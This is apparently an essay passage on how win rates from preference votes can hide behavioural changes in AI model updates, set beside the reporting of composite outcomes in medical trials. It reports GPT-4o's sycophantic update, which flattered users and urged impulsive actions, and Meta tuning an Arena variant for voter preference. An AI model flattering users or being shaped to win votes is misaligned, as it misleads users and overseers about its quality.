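Huang and colleagues had not singled out restraint in advance, and comparing many models on nine aspects will produce some large drops by chance. They therefore tested how often chance would produce a drop this large anywhere in their results, and found a probability below 0.5%. Among 26 updates from eight model families, the next largest fall in restraint was 0.47 points. GPT-5 also showed less restraint on a simpler measure, offering unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1.

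The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen and give advice only if asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points when Claude scored it, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 when judges from two other companies did. People have not rated these conversations on the same scale. In a separate set of real support conversations, the judges' scores correlated only weakly or moderately with participants' own ratings (0.15 or 0.40, depending on the method).

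Someone who wants a plan may prefer GPT-5 because it gives more advice, but the man in the truck probably wouldn't. The nine-part average doesn't help either of them choose. A later model, GPT-5.4, regained 1.71 points of restraint, so a company that skipped GPT-5 might never have noticed the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failed update did well in tests with users before its release. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version.

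The same account describes what OpenAI knew before the release:

| Source of evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Mostly good results |
| A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
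| Tests of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and users' choices between two side-by-side answers, which give a win rate. The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company weighed a vague unease against favorable test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

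The users in the A/B tests may well have liked the new version. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy praise in one conversation and stop trusting it after twenty. Counting how often the model endorsed bad ideas might have revealed the problem before the release. The episode fits earlier evidence that training can raise people's approval without making answers more correct, and that flattery helps answers win votes.

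Neither account gives figures, so outsiders don't know how much users preferred the new version or how much more often it flattered them. Companies seldom explain failed updates in this much detail, so outsiders also can't tell from this case how often good results in user tests hide such a change. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

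Sycophancy has persisted since then. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that all of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT became less sycophantic and contradicted users more when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn.

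### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A win rate can also come from a different model than the one released to the public. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, but attributed it to an "experimental chat version". Three days later, Chatbot Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference". The site changed its rules, added the public version to its rankings and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests.

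These records made it possible to compare the two versions' behavior. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the public version the same prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Their score, which they call strength, is defined as

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other, and *κ* measures how consistently that answer comes from the same version (0 for an even split, 1 for always). Because the toolkit sets chance agreement at one half, the product is simply the share of pairs in which the Arena version showed more of the trait minus the share in which the public version did.

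The Arena version scored 0.97 for longer answers, 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm. It scored −0.37 for formal language and −0.14 for following the requested output format. So the version voters saw was chattier and more enthusiastic in nearly every answer, and somewhat worse at following a requested format. Its rating of 1417 didn't show any of these differences. But strength, like a win rate, doesn't measure how large each difference is.

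There is evidence that these traits helped. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length, formatting, emojis and tone, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking. Length had by far the largest independent effect, and emojis had almost none. The researchers caution that better answers may also tend to be more positive.

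The public version did much worse with voters. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place. Voters may really have preferred the experimental version, and the 1417 rating described that version correctly. But it misled readers who took it as a description of the model they could download.

### Why the causes remain uncertain

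A before-and-after comparison can establish that two versions behave differently, but usually not why. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that too much training for helpfulness made GPT-5 quicker to give advice. One instruction restored its restraint, which shows that GPT-5 could still hold back, but not which part of the training made it stop doing so by default.

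Even OpenAI could give only an early assessment of the GPT-4o update. The update combined several changes, including changes in how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing this would require retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. Outsiders can't do that, and OpenAI's accounts don't describe such an experiment.

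In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through 741 saved stages of training and measured how readily each gave up its verdict on a moral question when a user disagreed. Most already did this before any fine-tuning, so preference optimization is not always the cause. Later training strengthened the tendency in some models and weakened it in others. It also largely determined which questions a model gave way on, and models with similar average scores gave way on different questions.

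When a commercial model was updated is sometimes unclear. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared GPT-5 results from mid-August and early October 2025, obtained through the same model name in OpenAI's API, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same both times, so a difference in the test procedure is a less likely explanation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can change a model without changing its name.

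That paper also reviews earlier studies of changes in released models, beginning with a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It finds that none of them states how small a change it could have detected. Without that figure, a report of "no change" may only mean that the test was too coarse. Xu and Wu avoid the problem by listing the items they couldn't classify. Even with 50 answers from each model, these made up 8% to 25% of the items in each comparison.

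## What medicine learned from combined outcomes

Clinical trials also often report several kinds of change as a single figure. A *composite outcome* counts a patient as having had an event if any of several things happens, such as a death, a stroke or a hospital stay. For more than twenty years, reviewers have checked how well these totals describe what happened to patients.

### A total made up mostly of hospital admissions

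EMPEROR-Preserved compared the drug empagliflozin with a placebo in 5,988 people with heart failure. Its main outcome was a death from cardiovascular causes or a hospital admission for heart failure, whichever came first. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, give the number of patients with each event:

| Event | Empagliflozin | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
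| Either event (the composite) | 415 | 511 | −96 |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 259 | 352 | −93 |
| Cardiovascular death | 219 | 244 | −25 |

Hospital admissions and deaths add up to more than the total because 148 patients were admitted and later died, and the composite counts only each patient's first event. In the drug group, 156 patients died without an earlier admission, compared with 159 in the placebo group. Admissions therefore account for 93 of the 96 fewer patients with an event in the drug group, and deaths for only three.

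The trial's hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, was 0.79, or a 21% lower rate with the drug. That figure is for the combined outcome, not deaths alone. The share of patients who died of cardiovascular causes was about 10% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024) explains that combining different kinds of events gives a trial more events to count, so it can detect an effect with fewer participants. In EMPEROR-Preserved, 926 patients had a first event of either kind but only 463 died of cardiovascular causes, so a trial of deaths alone would have needed many more patients or more years.

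### What reviewers found

Trials often find a statistically significant effect on a composite outcome but not on deaths. In *Composite outcomes in randomized trials* (2003), Freemantle, Calvert and colleagues reviewed 167 trials published in nine medical journals between 1997 and 2001, all with a composite that included death from any cause. In 60 of them, the treatment had a significant effect on the composite but not on deaths, and in 19 it had a significant effect on both. Researchers often choose a composite because they expect too few deaths to detect a difference, so some of the treatments in those 60 trials may have reduced deaths without the effect being detected.

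Effects on the most serious events do tend to be smaller, though. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues, 2007) examined 114 trials from six journals. Eleven doctors sorted the outcomes into five grades by their importance to patients. On average, treatments reduced the risk of death by 8% and the risk of minor events by 33%, both relative to the control group. Minor events also tended to contribute more cases to the combined outcomes, with a typical control-group rate of 8.0% compared with 3.3% for death.

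Ferreira-González and colleagues could test how much this mattered for 46 composites that mixed grave and lesser events. The effect was significant for 27 of them, but for only seven when they left out the events of moderate and minor importance. In one trial of radiation for narrowed bypass grafts, 43 patients had an event with the placebo and 22 with radiation. Only six of the events with the placebo and five with radiation were deaths or heart attacks, and nearly all the others were repeat procedures. Radiation reduced the composite of death, heart attack and repeat procedures, but the trial contains almost no evidence about its effect on death or heart attack. Readers can discover this only if the researchers publish results for each component, and just 68% of the 114 trials gave complete data on them.

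Authors also describe composites misleadingly. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 40 trials from 2008. Two reviewers who hadn't seen the results picked each composite's most important component, which was usually death. In 16 trials, the effect was significant for the composite but not for that component. The abstracts of 11 of these trials wrongly implied that that component had improved too.

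Two of the 11 abstracts listed all the components joined by "and", while the other nine named a class of events, such as "major cardiovascular events". Counting those nine as misleading is strict, because the phrase does describe the total. But a reader could easily take the result to apply to every event in the class, just as a reader of an AI paper could take a gain in "aggregate alignment performance" to mean that the model became more honest. In one of the 40 trials, the drug significantly reduced the composite of death and non-fatal heart attack but significantly increased deaths.

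### How the win ratio works

In 2012, Pocock and several other researchers introduced the win ratio to keep lesser events from crowding out deaths. It compares patients in pairs:

1. Rank the outcomes from gravest to least grave, for example death and then hospital admission.
2. Pair every treated patient with every patient in the control group.
3. In each pair, check who lived longer during the time for which researchers followed both patients. The one who did wins.
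4. If neither died in that time, compare the next outcome, such as who stayed out of hospital longer, and continue down the list. If no outcome separates the two patients, the pair is a tie.
5. Divide the treated group's wins by its losses.

Suppose a trial follows ten treated patients and ten controls for a year. In the treated group, one patient dies in month 10 and another goes into hospital in month 8. In the control group, one dies in month 4 and two go into hospital, in months 3 and 6. The other patients survive the year and stay out of hospital.

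The trial has 100 pairs. The control patient who died loses to all ten treated patients, including the one who died later, and the treated patient who died loses to the nine surviving controls. The treatment therefore has 10 wins and 9 losses on death. In the remaining 81 pairs, the two controls who were hospitalized lose to all nine surviving treated patients, which adds 18 wins. The treated patient who was hospitalized loses to the seven controls without an event, which adds 7 losses. The other 56 pairs are ties.

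With 28 wins and 16 losses, the win ratio is 1.75. It ignores the ties, but two related measures include them. *Net benefit*, also called the win difference, is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. *Win odds* add half the ties to each side before dividing, which gives (28 + 28) / (16 + 28), or 1.27. The second row of the table shows a trial in which only a tenth as many pairs have a winner:

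| Trial | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win ratio | Net benefit | Win odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 28% | 16% | 56% | 1.75 | 12 points | 1.27 |
| A tenth as many decided pairs | 2.8% | 1.6% | 95.6% | 1.75 | 1.2 points | 1.02 |

The win ratio is the same in both trials, although in the second the treatment makes no difference to the result of most pairs.

Each of these measures contains the same information as one of the two kinds of win rate. If we count each tie as half a win, the treatment's win rate in the first trial is 56%. The win odds are 56 divided by 44, and the net benefit is 56 minus 44, or 12 percentage points. If we drop the ties, the win rate is 64%, which corresponds to the win ratio of 1.75. An AI paper that drops ties has the same problem as a trial that reports only a win ratio.

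### Advocates and critics

The main argument for the win ratio is that it counts deaths that an ordinary composite leaves out. The PARTNER trial tested a catheter-inserted heart valve in 358 patients who were unsuitable for surgery. Sixty-one of them died after being readmitted to hospital, and an analysis of each patient's first event misses those deaths. The win ratio was 1.87 and the net benefit was 26.8 points, 18.6 of which came from deaths. Pocock and colleagues add that when a treatment prevents only lesser events, the win ratio rightly shows a smaller effect than an ordinary composite does.

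They recommend reporting net benefit next to the win ratio, which ignores ties. In EMPEROR-Preserved, for example, the win ratio was 1.25, but 75.6% of pairs were ties because most patients in both groups had neither event. These figures imply a net benefit of about 2.7 percentage points (Pocock and colleagues report 1.9, which doesn't match them).

Critics object that ranking the outcomes only sets the order in which they are checked, and a win on a grave outcome counts no more than a win on a minor one. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) points out that the least important outcome can therefore produce the entire result. This happened in TRILUMINATE, which tested a repair of a leaking heart valve in 350 patients. Each net benefit below is wins minus losses, divided by all 30,625 pairs.

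| Outcome, in order | Wins | Losses | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 | +0.8 |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 | −3.0 |
| Improvement of at least 15 points on a health questionnaire | 6,516 | 2,128 | +14.3 |
| All outcomes | 11,348 | 7,643 | +12.1 |

The overall win ratio of 1.48 was statistically significant, but treated patients did slightly worse on hospital admissions. The questionnaire accounted for all of the net benefit and offset a net loss on the other outcomes. Patients also knew whether they had received the repair, which may have affected their answers. Feeling better is a real benefit, so the trial may still have found something valuable, but the win ratio doesn't show that the benefit was in how patients felt.

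Pocock and colleagues agree that the overall figure doesn't fully describe this trial. They are more critical of DAPA-MI, which tested dapagliflozin in 4,017 people after a heart attack. Because few patients were having the events in the original composite, the researchers replaced it with a ranked list of seven outcomes before they knew how each group was doing. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly significant. Weight loss, ranked last, contributed a net benefit of almost five points. None of the first four outcomes, which included death and heart attack, contributed more than 0.3 points in either direction.

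The two sides disagree about ties. Ajufo and colleagues say that ignoring them greatly overstates the effect, and they usually prefer win odds, which were 1.28 in TRILUMINATE. Pocock and colleagues find win odds uninformative and prefer net benefit. A win ratio accurately describes the pairs that have a winner, but readers may think it describes all patients. Net benefit avoids this misreading more directly than win odds do, because it is a share of all pairs.

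Win ratios, like win rates, can run in a circle. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, found a trial in which group A outlived B, B outlived C, C outlived D, and D outlived A. The differences were so small that this circle may be due to chance, but they also prove that circles can exist no matter how many patients a trial has. In any circle of three treatments, at least one beats the next in no more than about 62% of pairs. This limit assumes that the outcomes of paired patients are independent, so it doesn't apply to AI tests, in which both models answer the same prompts. In the earlier circle of models A, B and C, all three win rates were 67%.

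### Publishing every component

Both critics and advocates of combined outcomes want trials to report each component, and this is now part of formal reporting guidelines. Walker, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials*, cite a 2022 extension of CONSORT, the standard guideline for trial reports, under which trials should report results for all components. Under a further extension, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, these results should preferably appear in the main text instead of an appendix.

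There is little sign that reporting has improved. Walker and colleagues found 76 intensive-care trials from 2012 to 2022 with composite outcomes, and 64.5% listed every component separately in the results table. Ferreira-González and colleagues found complete data in 68% of heart trials from 2002 and 2003, and Cordoba and colleagues found reliable figures in 60% of trials from 2008. The three reviews cover different fields and use different criteria, so they can't establish a trend. Nearly all the intensive-care trials also appeared before the 2022 rule, although reviewers had been giving the same advice for years.

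Reporting was worst for composites that look like a single measurement. Many intensive-care trials count the days that a patient spends alive and without a ventilator, which combines survival with time on a ventilator. Only 31% of trials with this type of measure called it a composite, and 53% listed each component. Among trials that counted patients with any of several events, the figures were 84% and 81%. A win rate has the same disadvantage, because readers can't tell from a figure like 60% that it combines several kinds of change.

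Publishing the components doesn't always solve the problem. Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou (2026), in *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, studied 38 composites from eight trials of newer drugs for kidney disease. They compared each composite with its gravest event, either kidney failure or cardiovascular death, by calculating

$$\text{index} = \frac{\ln(\text{hazard ratio for the composite})}{\ln(\text{hazard ratio for the gravest event})}$$

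An index of 1 means that the drug had the same relative effect on the composite and on the single outcome compared with it. In the CREDENCE trial, the hazard ratios were 0.70 for the composite and 0.68 for kidney failure, so the index is 0.92. In EMPA-KIDNEY, they were 0.72 for the composite and 0.84 for cardiovascular death, so the index is 1.88, and the estimated effect on the composite is almost twice that on cardiovascular death.

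| Index | Meaning | Composites |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | The composite exaggerates the effect on the gravest event | 12 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | The two effects roughly agree | 14 |
| 0 to 0.8 | The composite understates the effect | 10 |
| Below 0 | The two effects go in opposite directions | 2 |

Composites were thus almost as likely to understate the effect as to exaggerate it. Most of the individual estimates are imprecise, especially those for cardiovascular death, so some composites are probably in the wrong row. Agreement tended to be better when the most serious event made up a larger share of all events, but the number of components made no clear difference.

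Bellos and colleagues say that reporting each component separately is essential but not enough when less serious events make up most of the combined outcome. In EMPA-KIDNEY, for example, the 95% confidence interval for cardiovascular death runs from 0.60 to 1.19, so the drug might prevent 40% of these deaths or increase them by 19%. Publishing this result shows readers how uncertain the drug's effect on these deaths is, but a precise estimate would require data on more deaths.

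### What a preference vote lacks

The arithmetic of composites also applies to win rates, but a preference vote lacks the list of components that researchers write down before a trial. The list matters because outcomes can be combined in many ways. Cordoba and colleagues calculate that nine outcomes can form 502 composites, of which about 25 would be significant by chance if the treatment did nothing. In three of the trials they reviewed, the planned composite wasn't significant, but one that the researchers created later was.

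Researchers don't always keep to their lists. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a comparison of 102 trials with their original plans, which found that researchers had added, dropped or changed a main outcome in 62% of the reports, and that none of the reports mentioned it. Outsiders could discover these changes because the plans existed. When a language model or a visitor to Chatbot Arena picks the better of two answers, there is no plan to check, and analysts like Movva and colleagues can only estimate afterwards which features were associated with winning.

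AI researchers would therefore have to decide which behaviors to count, and measure each one, before they could follow medicine's rule and publish the components of a win rate. Asking the judge for separate marks may not be enough, because the judges in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues gave closely related marks for style and correctness.

One advantage of a vote over a list of outcomes is that it can reflect something nobody thought to include. PARAGLIDE-HF, a heart failure trial that Ajufo and colleagues discuss, ranked deaths, hospital admissions, urgent visits and a blood marker. Low blood pressure with symptoms was 50% more common with the new drug, but it couldn't count as a loss because it wasn't on the list. A judge comparing two answers can penalize an unexpected fault, but only after noticing it, whereas a trial that counts deaths includes a death even if the patient's doctor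 never suspected the drug.

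## What fuller reports would show and what they would cost

Publishing every component of a result, as medical guidelines require, would be a large change for AI research, where most papers don't even report how uncertain the total is. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 61.2%, the researchers defined what they were testing as a combination of several abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each one separately. Only 17.1% of the tests used a language model as a judge, so the review describes habits across the field, not win rates in particular.

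A broader survey found that readers usually can't repeat a published test either. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of the entries, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test. When several organizations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold about half the time. The database also has a field for linking to a plan the testers registered in advance, but nobody had filled it in. Some of the missing details may be in papers that the automatic collection missed.

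### A bare headline and a fuller report

*Probing Preference Representations*, a 2025 paper on reward models by Huo, Wang and colleagues, sums up one result in its introduction as an improvement of "+5.2 win rate points" on AlpacaEval. Readers who stop there don't learn the starting value, the margin of error or what the better answers were like.

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, report much more. In their method, a language model reads 20 preference pairs and writes rules that explain the choices. The rules that pass a check become a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The researchers compared the model Qwen 2.5 32B using these instructions with the same model after DPO on about 1,000 pairs. These are four of their seven results:

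| Source of the requests | Win rate against DPO | 95% interval | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 83% | 74–89% | 83% |
| Math | 75% | 66–82% | 71% |
| Psychotherapy | 71% | 53–84% | 73% |
| General requests | 58% | 48–67% | 59% |

The interval for general requests includes 50%, so the method may have no advantage there. Longer answers don't explain the wins. Krishnan and colleagues also say that the judge gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the psychotherapy pairs. They tried three models as rule writers for each source and reported the best one. Choosing the best model for each source gives an average win rate of 75%, compared with 71% for the best single rule writer.

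Such detail lets readers find problems that the researchers missed. Krishnan and colleagues write that length control never shifts a result by more than six points, but their table has one shift of nine, from 61% to 70%. More importantly, the 58% win rate on general requests was measured with GLM-5.1 as the judge, and an earlier experiment with the same settings but Gemma 4 as the judge found 29%.

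Even this report doesn't show which behaviors changed. It includes some of the model's instructions, such as to give direct answers without unnecessary apologies, but an instruction isn't evidence that the model followed it. Checking that would require counting the unnecessary apologies in the model's responses.

Several groups have proposed standards that would make such details routine. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) asked researchers to break results down by features likely to affect performance, design tests that vary those features, and publish the result for every test item. *EvalCards* (2025) used their article as a starting point for its review of reporting problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers AI developers' reports on chemical and biological risks, and Canada's government has published general guidance for evaluators (ISED,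 *What information should AI evaluators share?*). *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol for planning tests, asks evaluators to register their plan before they start and explain any later departures from it.

### Tables by category and behavior

The simplest addition to a win rate is a table with one row for each kind of request or each behavior. Burnell and colleagues illustrate its value with a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

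An average can rise even when one of its components falls sharply. Huo and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could detect six qualities of an answer from a reward model's internal activity. The classifier averaged 74.4% on the reward model UltraRM-13B and 73.5% on an ordinary chat model of the same size. But at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, it scored 54.5% on UltraRM-13B and 78.1% on the chat model.

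To make such a table, someone has to label the requests. *FLASK* (2023) labels each one by subject, difficulty and which of 12 skills it requires. Scoring at this level of detail brought a language model's ratings closer to human ones and made them less sensitive to changes in style. Feuer and colleagues got less encouraging results with separate marks.

Asking experts to judge each quality of an answer separately can reveal differences that a single vote would miss. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from three general models and OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. The physicians judged accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking, and could call a tie on each. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the percentage of wins minus the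 percentage of losses.

| Model | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Gemini and Claude were almost equal on accuracy but 17 points apart on usefulness. A physician choosing between them would want to know that.

OpenEvidence's lead calls for more caution because the company sent out the surveys, the questions came from its own users, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead on accuracy was smaller among physicians without accounts, and it fell to 14.1 points on questions from another source. Its largest lead, 38.8 points, was for quality of sources, although the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. Some of the marks may therefore reflect a general impression, even though experts gave them.

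A table also omits whatever its makers didn't think of or chose not to include. AI developers publish system cards with their new models to report the results of many tests. Carro and colleagues looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers and found little information about why the developers had tested some behaviors and not others, or whether they had run tests that they didn't report.

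### Distributions

A table of averages still doesn't show how evenly a model's advantage is spread over the prompts. To measure this, researchers can collect several answers to each prompt from both models, have the judge compare them in pairs and calculate a separate win rate for each prompt. Xu and Wu did something similar when they asked every question 50 times and marked each answer right or wrong.

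With fewer repetitions, many prompts look lopsided by chance. Suppose two models are equally good on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and a judge compares ten pairs of answers for each. On about 88 of the prompts (11%), one model will win at least eight of the ten comparisons by luck. A chart of the 805 results would seem to show strengths and weaknesses that don't exist.

Researchers can subtract this noise. If *m* is the average win rate, *V* the true variance between prompts and *k* the number of independent comparisons per prompt, the variance in the results will be about

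$$V + \frac{m(1-m) - V}{k}$$

If a model's true win rate were 60% on every prompt, the win rates measured from ten comparisons per prompt would still have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the observed standard deviation is 30 points, the standard deviation of the true win rates is about 27, so the model's advantage varies a lot between prompts. Judging ten AlpacaEval runs would cost less than $100, not including the cost of generating the answers.

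Reporting tie rates and the strength of each preference takes even less work, because the judge can give both in the same verdict. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians preferred Gemini's answer to Claude's for accuracy in 28.5% of comparisons, preferred Claude's in 26.4%, and called a tie in the other 45%. A win rate of 51% would have left out those ties. The researchers also recalculated the results counting only strong preferences as wins, and the pattern stayed the same. Strength ratings from automatic judges are less reliable, since Gao and colleagues found that a five-point scale made the judges' rankings worse.

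A report can also list the prompts on which the new model did worst. But the worst of 805 noisy results are partly due to chance, so researchers should retest those prompts with new answers before calling them failures.

### Transcripts and written descriptions

Numbers can describe only behaviors that somebody decided to count. Reading a model's answers can reveal other behaviors, but researchers who choose which examples to print can make almost any model look good. *Rigor in AI* (2025) warns about papers that illustrate a model's output with unusually compelling examples.

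One safeguard is to choose the examples at random, by a rule fixed before anyone reads the answers. A reader of 30 random answers has a 96% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one answer in ten, but only a 26% chance if it occurs in one in a hundred. Small samples are therefore useful for finding common behaviors but can't reliably rule out rare ones.

A stronger safeguard is to publish every answer and verdict, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. They describe an AI system that outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed some cancers that all six had found. Researchers could see this only by comparing results case by case. Sharing results at this level was rare when Burnell and colleagues wrote, and they cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

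A language model can read far more answers than a person can and describe how two models differ, as VibeCheck and the method of Movva and colleagues do. The descriptions then need a test on answers that the describing model hasn't seen, because a plausible description can still leave out much of what people cared about. Krishnan and colleagues ran such a test on their rules. They had a judge count how many rules each of two answers followed, and predicted that people had preferred the answer with the higher count. Across five datasets, these predictions were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 77% for the same judge without the rules. The rules raised accuracy from 45% to 67% for insecure computer code but lowered it from 74% to 69% on Stack Exchange questions.

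### Smaller samples and more false alarms

Dividing the results into categories makes each estimate less certain. If there are no ties and the win rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error on *n* prompts is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

This is 3.5 points for 805 prompts but 11 points for a category of 80. Halving a margin takes four times as many prompts.

This simple formula works badly for small samples and for win rates near 0% or 100%. Krishnan and colleagues instead used the Wilson interval, which isn't symmetrical. For 83 wins out of 100, it runs from 74% to 89%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested many methods in simulations and also recommends the Wilson interval for single win-or-lose percentages. It warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing results,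 because most versions gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

Testing more categories also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when no difference exists. In ten independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Ten tests would each use a 0.5% level, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But every margin of error grows by 43%, so the margin for a category of 80 prompts rises from 11 points to almost 16.

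Arawjo shows how much data such caution requires. He compared eight instructions for a small model that sorted customer messages, using test sets of 20 messages drawn from a larger set of 120. Someone who picked the highest-scoring instruction would have chosen a suboptimal one 43% of the time. With properly corrected intervals for all 28 pairs, 20 messages were enough to rule out even the worst instruction only 3% of the time, while 80 messages were enough 97% of the time.

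Naming the important behaviors before the test reduces the number of comparisons that need statistical correction. It also stops researchers from running fifty tests and reporting only the three with significant results. They can still explore the rest of the data, as long as they label what they find as a hypothesis and test it on new prompts.

Pooling is another way to make small categories more reliable. It moves each category's result toward the overall average, and moves it further the noisier the result is. Suppose the overall win rate is 57.5% and a category of 80 prompts scores 70%. If true win rates typically differ between categories by about 5 points, and the category's standard error is 5.6 points, the category's own result gets a weight of

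$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 5.6^2} = 0.44$$

The pooled estimate is 57.5 + 0.44 × 12.5, or 63%. Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they can hide a category that really is far from the others, which is what a safety team is looking for. A report should therefore print the unpooled figures too.

None of these methods helps much with rare events. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 805 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.37%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none ((1 − 0.0037)⁸⁰⁵ ≈ 0.05). A service that answers a million requests a day would give 3,700 dangerous answers a day at that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can find rare failures faster by choosing prompts that are likely to provoke them, but the rate on those prompts doesn't show how often the failures would happen in ordinary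 use.

### Correcting a judge with a few human verdicts

Larger samples don't remove a judge's biases. In the medical study by Feng and colleagues, three language models judged the same pairs as the physicians. They usually agreed on the best tool, but their rank correlations with the physicians ranged from −0.20 to 0.47. Having physicians judge every pair is slow. At the median time of 127 seconds per comparison, the study's 1,156 comparisons would take about 41 hours.

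Arawjo recommends a compromise called *prediction-powered inference*, which other statisticians introduced earlier:

1. Have the language model judge every pair of answers.
2. Choose some of the pairs at random and have people judge them too.
3. On those pairs, calculate how far the people's average score differs from the judge's.
4. Add this difference to the judge's average over all pairs.

If *j* is the judge's score, *h* the human one, *N* the number of pairs and *n* the number that people judged, the corrected win rate is

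$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} (h_i - j_i)$$

Arawjo's version also gives the judge less weight when its verdicts poorly predict the human ones. The method works even if nobody knows what the judge's bias is. In one of his simulated examples, new instructions make a model's feedback better but shorter, and the judge favors long answers. The judge's scores for the old and new feedback were nearly the same (a difference of −0.08 points on a 25-point scale). After correction with human scores for 15 items, the estimated gain was 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5.

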